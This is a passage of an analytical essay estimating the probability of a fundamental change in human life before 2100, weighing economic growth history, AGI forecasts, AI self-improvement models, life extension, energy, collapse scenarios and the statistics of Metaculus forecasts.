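In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence that growth was already accelerating before industrialization and found almost none. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks it at least as likely that the growth rate rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, as that it had been rising with the size of the economy for millennia.

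A modest error in the population data is enough to remove the early acceleration. In the series Kremer used, the world population was about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year before then | Growth per year from then to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

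If the world had 255 million people in the year 1, population growth slowed over the next 1,500 years. No census of the whole world survives from that time, and the figure is quite possibly wrong by enough to explain the apparent slowdown.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable. But he points out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. He adds that a model with several separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

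Christiano and Garfinkel both have a point, but Christiano's matters more for the date. Roodman lowered or raised all his GWP figures in proportion to their uncertainty, by a factor of 2.7 for the earliest ones, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. His result depends mostly on the past few centuries. Garfinkel's critique is more damaging to the claim that growth has followed a single law since the first farmers, which was the main reason to expect the law to apply to the next century.

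Garfinkel's critique also leaves open why growth jumped. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky regards it as undisputed that the modern phase is far shorter and faster than earlier ones, and asks whether continuous acceleration or a new growth mode produced it. A sharp bend in the growth curve does not prove that a new growth mode began. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) reproduces such a bend with one unchanging process, in which people modify goods or combine up to four of them and occasionally get something useful.

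With 50 kinds of goods there are 1,225 possible pairs, and with 500 there are 124,750. Even if only a small, constant share of combinations works, progress is slow for thousands of years and then speeds up sharply. Koppl and colleagues chose their numbers to match world output since the year 1, so the match is only weak evidence for their model. The model does show that the absence of acceleration before 1500 would not rule out an accelerating process.

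### The steady reading, with fewer people and harder ideas

Most economists start from the recent record. Income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Other countries have grown faster, but mainly while catching up with richer ones, as Japan did before it slowed. If income per head worldwide grew at 1.7 per cent a year, it would be 3.4 times today's level in 2100.

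In a survey published in 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts to forecast growth in world income per head from 2010 to 2100. The median forecast was 2.1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At that median rate, income per head in 2100 would be 4.6 times today's. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 13 per cent chance that growth averages at least the 3.3 per cent a year needed to meet the draft rule's income condition. Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson built a joint statistical model of 113 countries using data from 1900 to 2017, and also found very wide uncertainty a century ahead.

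A bell curve of that width gives explosive growth a probability of practically zero. That figure comes from the shape of the curve, so the experts' answers are not strong evidence for it. Their answers, like the statistical model, also summarise a period that contains no explosive growth.

There are good reasons to expect growth to slow. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that each further improvement takes more research than the last. For the American economy, they estimate that each 1 per cent rise in productivity increases the research needed for the next 1 per cent by about 3.1 per cent. To keep productivity growing steadily, the research workforce has to grow about three times as fast as productivity. It has grown this fast so far because population grew and a rising share of people went into research, but that share cannot rise for ever.

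Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, took the argument further in *The End of Economic Growth?*, where he asks what happens if population shrinks. Suppose income is now growing by 1.7 per cent a year and the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year (illustrative figures). If ideas stay equally hard to find, growth falls in step with the number of researchers, and all the growth still to come multiplies income by

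e^(0.017 ÷ 0.01) = e^1.7 ≈ 5.5

If ideas also get harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, the multiple is only

(1 + 3.1 × 1.7)^(1 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.8

If growth stagnated as Jones describes, income would never double again, but most of that stagnation would come too late to decide a question about 2100. The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population peaking in the 2080s, and countries such as India can still put many more people into research. Jones's argument makes 3.3 per cent growth less likely this century, but it doesn't make zero growth the natural forecast.

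In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman answers that growth has slowed before, and each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. This is true but a little too convenient, because we call something a slowdown only once growth has picked up again. His better argument is that economists have no good theory of why growth has been so steady. Jones once suggested that population growth explained it, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income per head kept growing at about the same pace.

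### Could AI restart the loop?

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson reconciles the two readings. In the models he finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a steadily growing population, which fits the past 140 years. If extra output also produces extra people, the same models give accelerating growth, which fits the long period up to the nineteenth century. The forecast therefore depends on whether extra output will again produce extra workers.

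A simplified version of Roodman's condition shows how strong the link must be. Let *a* be the share of production that comes from inputs people can add to by reinvesting output. Let φ describe how past discoveries affect the next one, with negative values when ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

a + φ(1 − a) > 0

Roodman applies the method of Bloom and colleagues to his own equations and gets a φ of about −3, which means *a* has to exceed 0.75. In his illustrative economy, machines and buildings contribute 30 per cent of production, workers 30 per cent, workers' skills 30 per cent, and natural resources the remaining 10.

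| Inputs that grow when output grows | a | Does growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | 0.3 | No |
| Machines, buildings and skills | 0.6 | No |
| Machines, buildings, skills and workers, as under Malthus | 0.9 | Yes |
| Machines and buildings, with AI doing all human work | 0.9 | Yes |

AI workers are capital, so a firm can use its profits to build more of them, and they don't take years to grow up as people do. On these figures, AI would have to supply three-quarters of what workers and their skills now contribute before growth could keep accelerating. Automating writing, coding and customer service alone would not be enough.

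Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), finds that standard growth models typically give explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Davidson also argues that forecasters should leave some probability for another acceleration, because nobody has a trustworthy theory of why growth sped up or why it then levelled off. This second argument is sensible, but it repeats the base-rate argument and should not be counted as separate evidence.

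Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in more detail, add that the AI workforce could grow as fast as people build computers, far faster than any human population has grown. Automating a large part of the economy within a few years would also cause a large temporary jump in output, even if growth then slowed.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results balance on a knife edge. Diminishing returns keep growth finite if the returns to accumulated inputs are even slightly below a critical value, while output goes to infinity if they are slightly above it. This is right, but it counts at least as much against steady growth. In the condition above, any *a* over 0.75 gives acceleration, and reinvestment alone produces steady growth only at exactly 0.75. The objection still has some force because nobody has measured whether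 a highly automated economy would be above or below the critical value.

Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Suppose making something takes ten one-hour tasks and machines start doing nine of them instantly. The tenth still takes a person an hour, so each worker's output rises tenfold and then stops rising. The condition above understates this problem because it assumes that plenty of one input can make up for scarcity of another. If some work has to stay human for technical, legal or personal reasons, it will take up a growing share of costs until it determines how fast the whole economy can grow.

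Even if bottlenecks of this kind prevent explosive growth, the world could still be transformed by the draft rule's standards. A tenfold rise in output per worker, spread over 40 years, adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth. If ordinary people shared in the gains, median income would pass the rule's threshold without GWP ever growing by 30 per cent a year, so a forecaster can reject explosive growth and still expect a tenfold rise in income.

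Research since 2025 has concentrated on how AI might speed up its own development. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published GATE, a model that links spending on computing to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to economic growth. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computing it would take to automate all work. Nobody knows that figure, so GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting when explosive growth would begin.

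*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies Jones's theory of ideas to AI systems that do AI research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, times the efficiency with which the software uses it, A. Efficiency then grows according to

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing power held constant, A becomes infinite in finite time if λ is larger than β. Doubling the researchers at most doubles the progress, so λ is normally no more than 1, and β for the American economy as a whole is about 3.1. An explosion would therefore require ideas in AI software to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general.

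Earlier models usually assume that AI research is already fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead derives the conditions for a software explosion from the speed of that automation, which researchers can observe now by tracking the length of the tasks AI completes. In either case, a software explosion would not by itself cause an explosion in GWP. Better software has to be used to build houses, harvest crops and treat patients before most people's lives change.

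### From growth rates to a probability

A forecaster can combine the two readings by giving each a weight. Suppose the steady reading gives a 13 per cent chance of meeting the draft rule's income condition, as the survey implies, and the accelerating reading gives a 90 per cent chance, leaving 10 per cent for a collapse or gains that most people never receive.

| Weight on the accelerating reading | Chance of tenfold median income |
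|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 52% |

For a yes, the rule also requires either a life expectancy of 100 or a world in which most adults do not work for a living. Steady growth of 3.3 per cent a year would probably bring about neither, so that scenario adds perhaps 2 or 3 percentage points to the chance of a yes. An AI-driven acceleration would very likely meet the condition on work, so the chance of a yes is almost the same as the chance of acceleration.

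On the growth record alone, a weight of 10 to 20 per cent on a return to accelerating growth seems reasonable. The growth rate has not risen for sixty years, which counts heavily against simply extending the curve, but the weight stays well above zero because one explanation can account for both this period and the earlier acceleration. A higher weight would require evidence about technology, rather than past gross world product, showing that machines are about to replace most human work.

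This range agrees with the base rate from past revolutions, but that should not make a forecaster much more confident. The people clock gives each birth the same chance of bringing a revolution, much as Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of an invention. If inventions now depend more on research budgets or computers than on the number of people alive, both estimates are wrong for the same reason.

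## Judging the routes by which change could come

The growth record alone supports a probability of 10 to 20 per cent for a return to accelerating growth, and only evidence about technology could justify a higher figure. AI is the obvious place to look for that evidence, but fundamental change could also come from much longer lives, altered bodies or brains, abundant energy, settlements in space, or a collapse of civilisation. Adding up separate probabilities for these routes would count some futures several times, because many of the routes depend on AI.

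Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give a 75 per cent chance that a therapy which substantially slows or reverses ageing will exist before 2040, if humanity survives. They also give 75 per cent to world output doubling within some four-year period by the end of 2040, and 40 per cent to civilisation using more than 100 times as much energy by then. They expect all three for the same reason, that AI will take over science and engineering. If it doesn't, all three become unlikely, so the chance of at least one is probably not far above 75 per cent. If the three were independent, it would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 96 per cent.

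### One split instead of many

It is safer to split the future on a single event, such as the arrival of AGI before 2100:

P(change) = P(AGI) × P(change given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(change without AGI)

Every future belongs to exactly one of the two branches, depending on whether AGI arrives before 2100. If AGI arrives in 2060 and produces a cure for ageing in 2070, the forecaster counts the cure in the first branch and does not count it again under life extension. The second branch covers only worlds without AGI before 2100, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely the other routes are in those worlds, not across all futures.

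Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with larger versions of this method, called conditional trees, in which each forecast assumes particular answers to earlier questions. Extra branches help people see where they disagree. But they also require more estimates about worlds the forecaster considers unlikely, and most people are bad at imagining such worlds.

### When forecasters expect AGI

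Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. The most detailed recent ones come from a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were selected. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it is that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

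The Institute's definition is demanding. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human, so AGI could exist for a while without displacing many workers. The definition also leaves out physical work. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, and the draft rule's condition on work will stay out of reach until machines can also farm, build and nurse. (A footnote in the Institute's summary gives a different standard, under which AI has to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

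The 80 per cent is also a forecast of how a panel will vote. The panel might refuse the label for years after a system had earned it, or award it too early. An earlier question asked what percentage of panellists would choose a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a probability. But someone who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" will answer 23 even though they think "rapid" has almost no chance of winning. Commenters on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected, and the Institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

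Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026 their median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system must fool judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car when given suitable hardware, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Another question, on "weakly general" AI that doesn't have to operate a robot, had a median of August 2028. Passing a set of tests is much easier than beating strong professionals in every desk job, so the two groups may disagree less than their dates suggest.

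Forecasts can change with the wording of the question, even when the people are the same. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, published in a journal in 2026, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first.

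| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at all desk work, as judged by a panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
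| AI Impacts, surveyed 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, surveyed 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

These forecasts also change quickly. FutureSearch compared forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, the prominent AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later. In early 2026 they moved them earlier again, after rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic. AI company leaders have tended to expect AGI sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in January 2025 they gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2026, without clearly defining the term.

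The expert panel may err in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Software tasks are only a small part of work, but the result is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late.

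A few years' difference in the median hardly matters for a question about 2100. Only the panel's forecast gives a probability for AGI before 2100, so its 80 per cent is the best starting value. Trusting the researchers' answer about occupations would lower the estimate below 50 per cent, and trusting Metaculus would raise it well above 80.

### A technology of the century or of the millennium

A date for AGI doesn't tell a forecaster how much human life would change afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about this more directly, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Panellists divide 100 per cent among the levels from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wiper) to 10 (the rise of humans), according to how large they expect AI's net impact to be by the end of 2040. These are the average answers from 2026:

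| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below: technology of the decade at most | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8: technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9: technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10: a new epoch | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts now put the probability of level 9 or above at 35 per cent. Murphy and colleagues reported 32 per cent for experts when the panel first answered in 2025, and 22 per cent for the general public. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, more than the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06.

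The 35 per cent is not the chance of a fundamental change before 2100, because it comes from a different question. Level 9 is a looser standard, since it includes the wheel as well as agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, but the deadline is sixty years earlier, which makes a yes less likely. The answers are also less reliable than ordinary forecasts because nobody will score them. The question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", and the Institute offered prizes for the best written reasons instead.

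The median expert's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.25) of AGI by 2039, but experts on average give AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering as much as agriculture by 2040. Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. The rest suggests that many experts think AI could have an enormous effect before it can do every desk job, or without ever being able to. The no-AGI branch therefore has to include powerful AI that doesn't meet the definition of AGI.

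### Can AI speed up its own development?

The strongest reason to expect a fundamental change after AGI is that scientific research is mostly desk work, so AGI could, by definition, do most of it, including the research that improves AI. If that feedback is strong, many inventions that would otherwise have taken centuries could arrive before 2100.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress in AI speeds up without any growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. It occurs if

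(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The first factor describes how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They set the third factor at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

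The condition then becomes 1 × 6.5 × (effect of AI ability on research) > 1, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds enough ability to double research effort, which is the increase required for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. The best available estimate is lower, at about 9 per cent a point. It assumes an even effect across points and is based on a report by Anthropic's staff that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless people kept adding researchers and computers.

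Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and the observed 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because AI labs are using far more computing power for AI researchers, which would raise the threshold again. The feedback is probably too weak at present, but it is getting stronger, and nobody outside the labs has the data to say how far it is from the threshold.

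Fast progress doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It concludes that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more on computers.

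An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. AI might also improve mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, which would help AI research but do little for nursing or building. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

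Near-term forecasts reflect this uncertainty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The median expert in METR's pilot study gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Even if a system that can build its own successor arrives twenty years after 2028, about half a century will remain before 2100.

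### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a sudden transformation. They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method is only the first step. Companies then have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to adapt to them. Each step takes time, even when the invention is excellent.

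Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the belts and shafts that carried power to the machines, and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread for similar reasons, and to spread most slowly where errors can kill. They also expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

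So far, the evidence on adoption fits their account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. In a review of the year's evidence on AGI, Wiblin (2026) describes the nature of the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Experimenters have tried to measure this gap by letting AI managers run a real café and a shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

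Politics could slow change further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. Governments could also require a human doctor, judge or driver long after a machine had become better at the job. Medical trials, too, would still have to wait for patients to age.

These are good arguments against a transformation by 2035, but much weaker ones against a transformation by 2100. If AGI arrived in 2050 and took as long to spread as electricity did in factories, it would still have transformed the economy by about 2090. The Industrial Revolution, one of the two examples that define the question, also depended on slow changes in firms, laws and habits.

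AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, whereas AI that can do any desk job could rewrite a company's software and train its staff. Ren and Khoja give a 65 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, AI workers will be able to join a company like a new employee and work alone for weeks. They are optimists, but any AGI that meets the Institute's definition would have this ability.

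For 2100, the most important claim in the normal-technology argument is that people will stay in charge. If most adults are still paid to supervise machines, the draft rule's condition on work is not met. The question would then resolve yes only if income rose tenfold and life expectancy reached 100, both together. A tenfold rise in income is less extreme than it sounds, because the world's median person lives on less than ten dollars a day, and ten times that is an ordinary income in a rich country today.

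A fundamental change doesn't have to be a good one, however. In January 2025, the community prediction from 387 forecasters on Metaculus was a 50 per cent chance that the arrival of AI far smarter than people will go well (*Will there be a positive transition ...*). A forecaster could agree with that figure and still consider a fundamental change almost certain after AGI.

### Longer lives, better brains, cheap energy and space

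World life expectancy would have to rise by about 27 years, from roughly 73, to reach the draft rule's threshold of 100. It has risen by about that much since 1950, but largely because far fewer children die, a gain that can't be repeated. Among adults, the yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age therefore adds only about eight years of life, and even Japan, at about 85, would need to halve it twice to reach 100. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990, and they consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

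The therapy in Ren and Khoja's forecast would have to do that, but in a trial with as few as 100 people. It counts if it lowers participants' average biological age, estimated from chemical and cellular markers, by ten years and improves at least two age-related measures of health by a quarter. Even if everyone took it and gained ten years of life, world average life expectancy would be about 83.

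Human enhancement is slower still, because most genetic methods work only on people who have not yet been born. Someone conceived in 2080 will be about 20 in 2100, younger than most adults. The known effects are also small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Ren and Khoja give an 80 per cent chance that by 2050 there will be a child who combines a grandmaster's chess rating, several science olympiad gold medals, five languages and the musical skill to enter the Juilliard School. Even so, one such child would not change the human condition for everyone else.

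Abundant energy would affect everyone, though perhaps less than people hope. The world spends very roughly a tenth of its output on energy. If energy became free and people used no more of it, spending that tenth on other things would make them about 11 per cent richer. Larger gains would have to come from new uses, such as desalinating water for deserts or pulling carbon dioxide out of the air, and those need equipment and labour as well as power. Ren and Khoja's forecast of a hundredfold rise in energy use by 2040 would require growth of about 36 per cent a year, compared with the recent 2 per cent. Their forecast also isn't about human life, since it could be met by an AI civilisation using the energy after humanity had died out.

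Space settlement has the same problem of scale as the gifted child. If a million people a year left Earth for fifty years, they would make up about half a per cent of a population of ten billion. The median person in 2100 would still live on Earth, even though a historian in the year 3000 might consider a Mars settlement the most important event of the century.

None of these four routes can meet the draft rule by itself, because the rule requires two of its three conditions. Someone who thinks living to 150 would be a fundamental change even with ordinary jobs and incomes would need to loosen the rule and raise the forecast a little. In a world without AGI, 1 per cent for the four routes together seems high enough.

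### Collapse and other worlds without AGI

If AGI has not arrived by 2100, something must have prevented it. The cause could be a technical obstacle or a lasting ban, but it could also be a war or a depression that destroyed the chip industry. Collapse is therefore more likely in futures without AGI than across all possible futures.

Nuclear war is the clearest route to collapse. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how soot from burning cities would affect harvests, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. The draft rule would count such a war only if the damage met its collapse conditions for five years running, and the soot would clear within about a decade. A 4 per cent chance of lasting collapse, given no AGI, is several times the base rate from the farming era. That seems reasonable because a disaster could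 be the reason AGI didn't arrive, and because this century has nuclear weapons.

AI that falls just short of AGI warrants at least as high a probability. A system that outperformed professionals in all but a few occupations would not meet the Institute's definition of AGI but could still replace most workers. Adding 5 per cent for this gives a total of 10 per cent for fundamental change without AGI. The three figures can be added because they cover separate scenarios within the same branch.

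### Putting the numbers together

The copy of the Metaculus question from October 2024 showed a forecast of 99 per cent. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance, that total requires change to be certain given AGI and 95 per cent likely without it:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99

The evidence on the other routes gives little support to a probability of 95 per cent. Even someone who thought change was certain without AGI would need to put the probability of change with AGI at 98.75 per cent. The forecasters must have been more confident of AGI than the panel is, or have used a much lower standard for fundamental change.

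The chance of change given AGI is easier to estimate if the first branch is split by date. The panel's figures divide the century into five periods with a probability of about 20 per cent each. The other inputs in this table are judgements, and all are conditional on humanity surviving, since extinction voids the question. "Automation spreads" means that machines do most physical and mental work early enough to satisfy the draft rule. If this happens, ordinary people have a 90 per cent chance of sharing in the gains, as in the growth estimate.

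| AGI arrives | Probability | Automation spreads | Most people share in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 65% | 90% | 11.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 60% | 90% | 10.8% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 50% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 25% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% | – | – | 2.0% |
| **Total** | | | | **38%** |

The last contribution is the 10 per cent chance of change without AGI, multiplied by 20 per cent. The first four add up to 36 per cent, so the chance of change given AGI is 36 ÷ 80, or 45 per cent. It falls for later dates because the draft rule needs the new conditions to be in place by 2095. Varying the inputs shows which of them matter most:

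| P(AGI) | P(change given AGI) | P(change without AGI) | P(change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 80% | 45% | 10% | 38% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 45% | 10% | 31% |
| 95% | 45% | 10% | 43% |

Starting from the 38 per cent case, raising the chance of AGI by ten points adds only 3.5 points to the total, while raising the chance of change given AGI by ten points adds 8. For this question, it would be more useful to argue about robots, laws and who receives the income than about when AGI will arrive, where public argument concentrates.

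The 38 per cent can be checked against the base rate. A forecaster who began at 8 per cent, the equal mixture of the farming and people clocks, would need a Bayes factor of about 7 to reach it. If one past century in ten produced equally convincing false alarms, the Bayes factor can be at most 10, so 38 per cent already assumes evidence not far below the maximum strength. The figure for automation spreading should be lower for a forecaster who thinks false alarms have been more common, and could be higher for one who thinks no earlier century had anything comparable to AI.

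## Collecting forecasts and reading the result

Most people who have forecast this question on Metaculus put the probability well above 38 per cent. In a copy of Jgalt's question from about October 2024, the median of 272 forecasters was 99 per cent. In an earlier copy, the community prediction was 77 per cent after 140 forecasts. The earlier copy is undated, but it can be placed fairly safely in early 2021. It belongs with the data files of Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts. NunoSempere (2021) corrected some of those files on 19 February, and *Introducing Metaforecast* (NunoSempere and ozziegooen, 2021) announced the tool on 7 March. The copy also lists a probability of 99 per cent for a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold had achieved in November 2020.

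The record has only two values, almost four years apart, and the later one is now two years old. The 2024 copy also gives the mean forecast, which was only 86.3 per cent.

### Median, mean and the limits on forecasts

A median of 99 per cent means that at least half the forecasters entered 99 or more. It would stay at 99 whatever the others entered. The mean depends on everybody. If the upper half averaged about 99, the lower half must have averaged 2 × 86.3 − 99, or about 74 per cent. (This ignores the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts.)

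Very different groups of forecasters could produce those two figures. Nearly everyone in the lower half may have leaned towards yes, with forecasts between 50 and 95 per cent. Alternatively, 87 per cent of the forecasters may have entered 99 and the other 13 per cent, about 35 people, may have entered 1. The first group differs in confidence, while a split as sharp as the second would more likely come from two readings of "fundamentally".

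The same gap appears at the other end of the scale. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 19.1 per cent among 44 forecasters. If eight people entered 99 per cent and everybody else entered 1 per cent, the mean would be about that high. Those eight might be answering as a joke, or they might be the only ones who had thought about the question, but the median would be 1 per cent either way.

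One way to choose between the two figures is to compare their results under the logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who enters 99 instead of 86.3 gains about 0.14 points if the answer is yes and loses about 2.6 if it is no, so entering 99 raises their expected score only if they think a yes is more than 95 per cent likely.

Metaculus also limits how extreme a forecast can be. It used to accept only forecasts between 1 and 99 per cent, but by January 2025 the forecasts on jzima's extinction question went as low as 0.1 per cent. Such limits protect forecasters from extremely bad scores, but a person who entered 99 per cent under the old limits and never updated it may have meant either 99 per cent or certainty.

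The table shows how the limits affect the results for the invented crowd in which 87 per cent choose the highest forecast allowed and 13 per cent choose the lowest. The last column shows the average of the logarithms of the odds, converted back to a probability. This method gives extreme forecasts more influence.

| Forecasts allowed | Median | Mean | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 99% | 99% | 86.3% | 96.8% |
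| 0.1% to 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 99.4% |

Widening the limits cuts the median probability of a "no" answer to a tenth of its previous value, even though nobody has learned anything about 2100, while the mean hardly changes. When people disagree this much about what a question means, the mean is a better figure to quote than the median, and a histogram would be better than either.

### Why the forecast rose

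New evidence could explain some of the rise from 77 to 99 per cent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the two copies, and many people changed their minds about AI. But moving from 77 per cent (odds of about 3.3 to 1) to 99 per cent (99 to 1) would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 30. If such evidence also appears in one out of ten centuries without a fundamental change, its Bayes factor can be at most 10, which would raise 77 per cent to 97.

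A looser reading of the question could also raise a person's forecast, even if their expectations about AI stayed the same. Someone who thought in 2021 that a change had to be as deep as the adoption of farming might have decided by 2024 that a world full of capable chatbots was different enough.

The median could also have risen from 77 to 99 without anyone changing their mind. The early copy records 140 forecasts from at most 140 people, so at least 132 of the 272 forecasters arrived later. If 132 newcomers all entered 99, only five of the original forecasters had to be at 99 for the median to reach it. The mean of 86.3 per cent fits this explanation well, because the other 140 forecasters would then average about 74, close to the original median of 77.

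That agreement shows that a jump of 22 points can happen without anyone learning anything. It doesn't prove that the newcomers caused the rise, because many other sequences of events would give the same totals. Metaculus could separate the explanations by publishing the forecasts of people who answered on both dates. It could also describe five or six futures and ask forecasters whether each would count as a "yes" before they enter a probability, which would show how they were reading the question.

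### Checking 99 per cent against other forecasts

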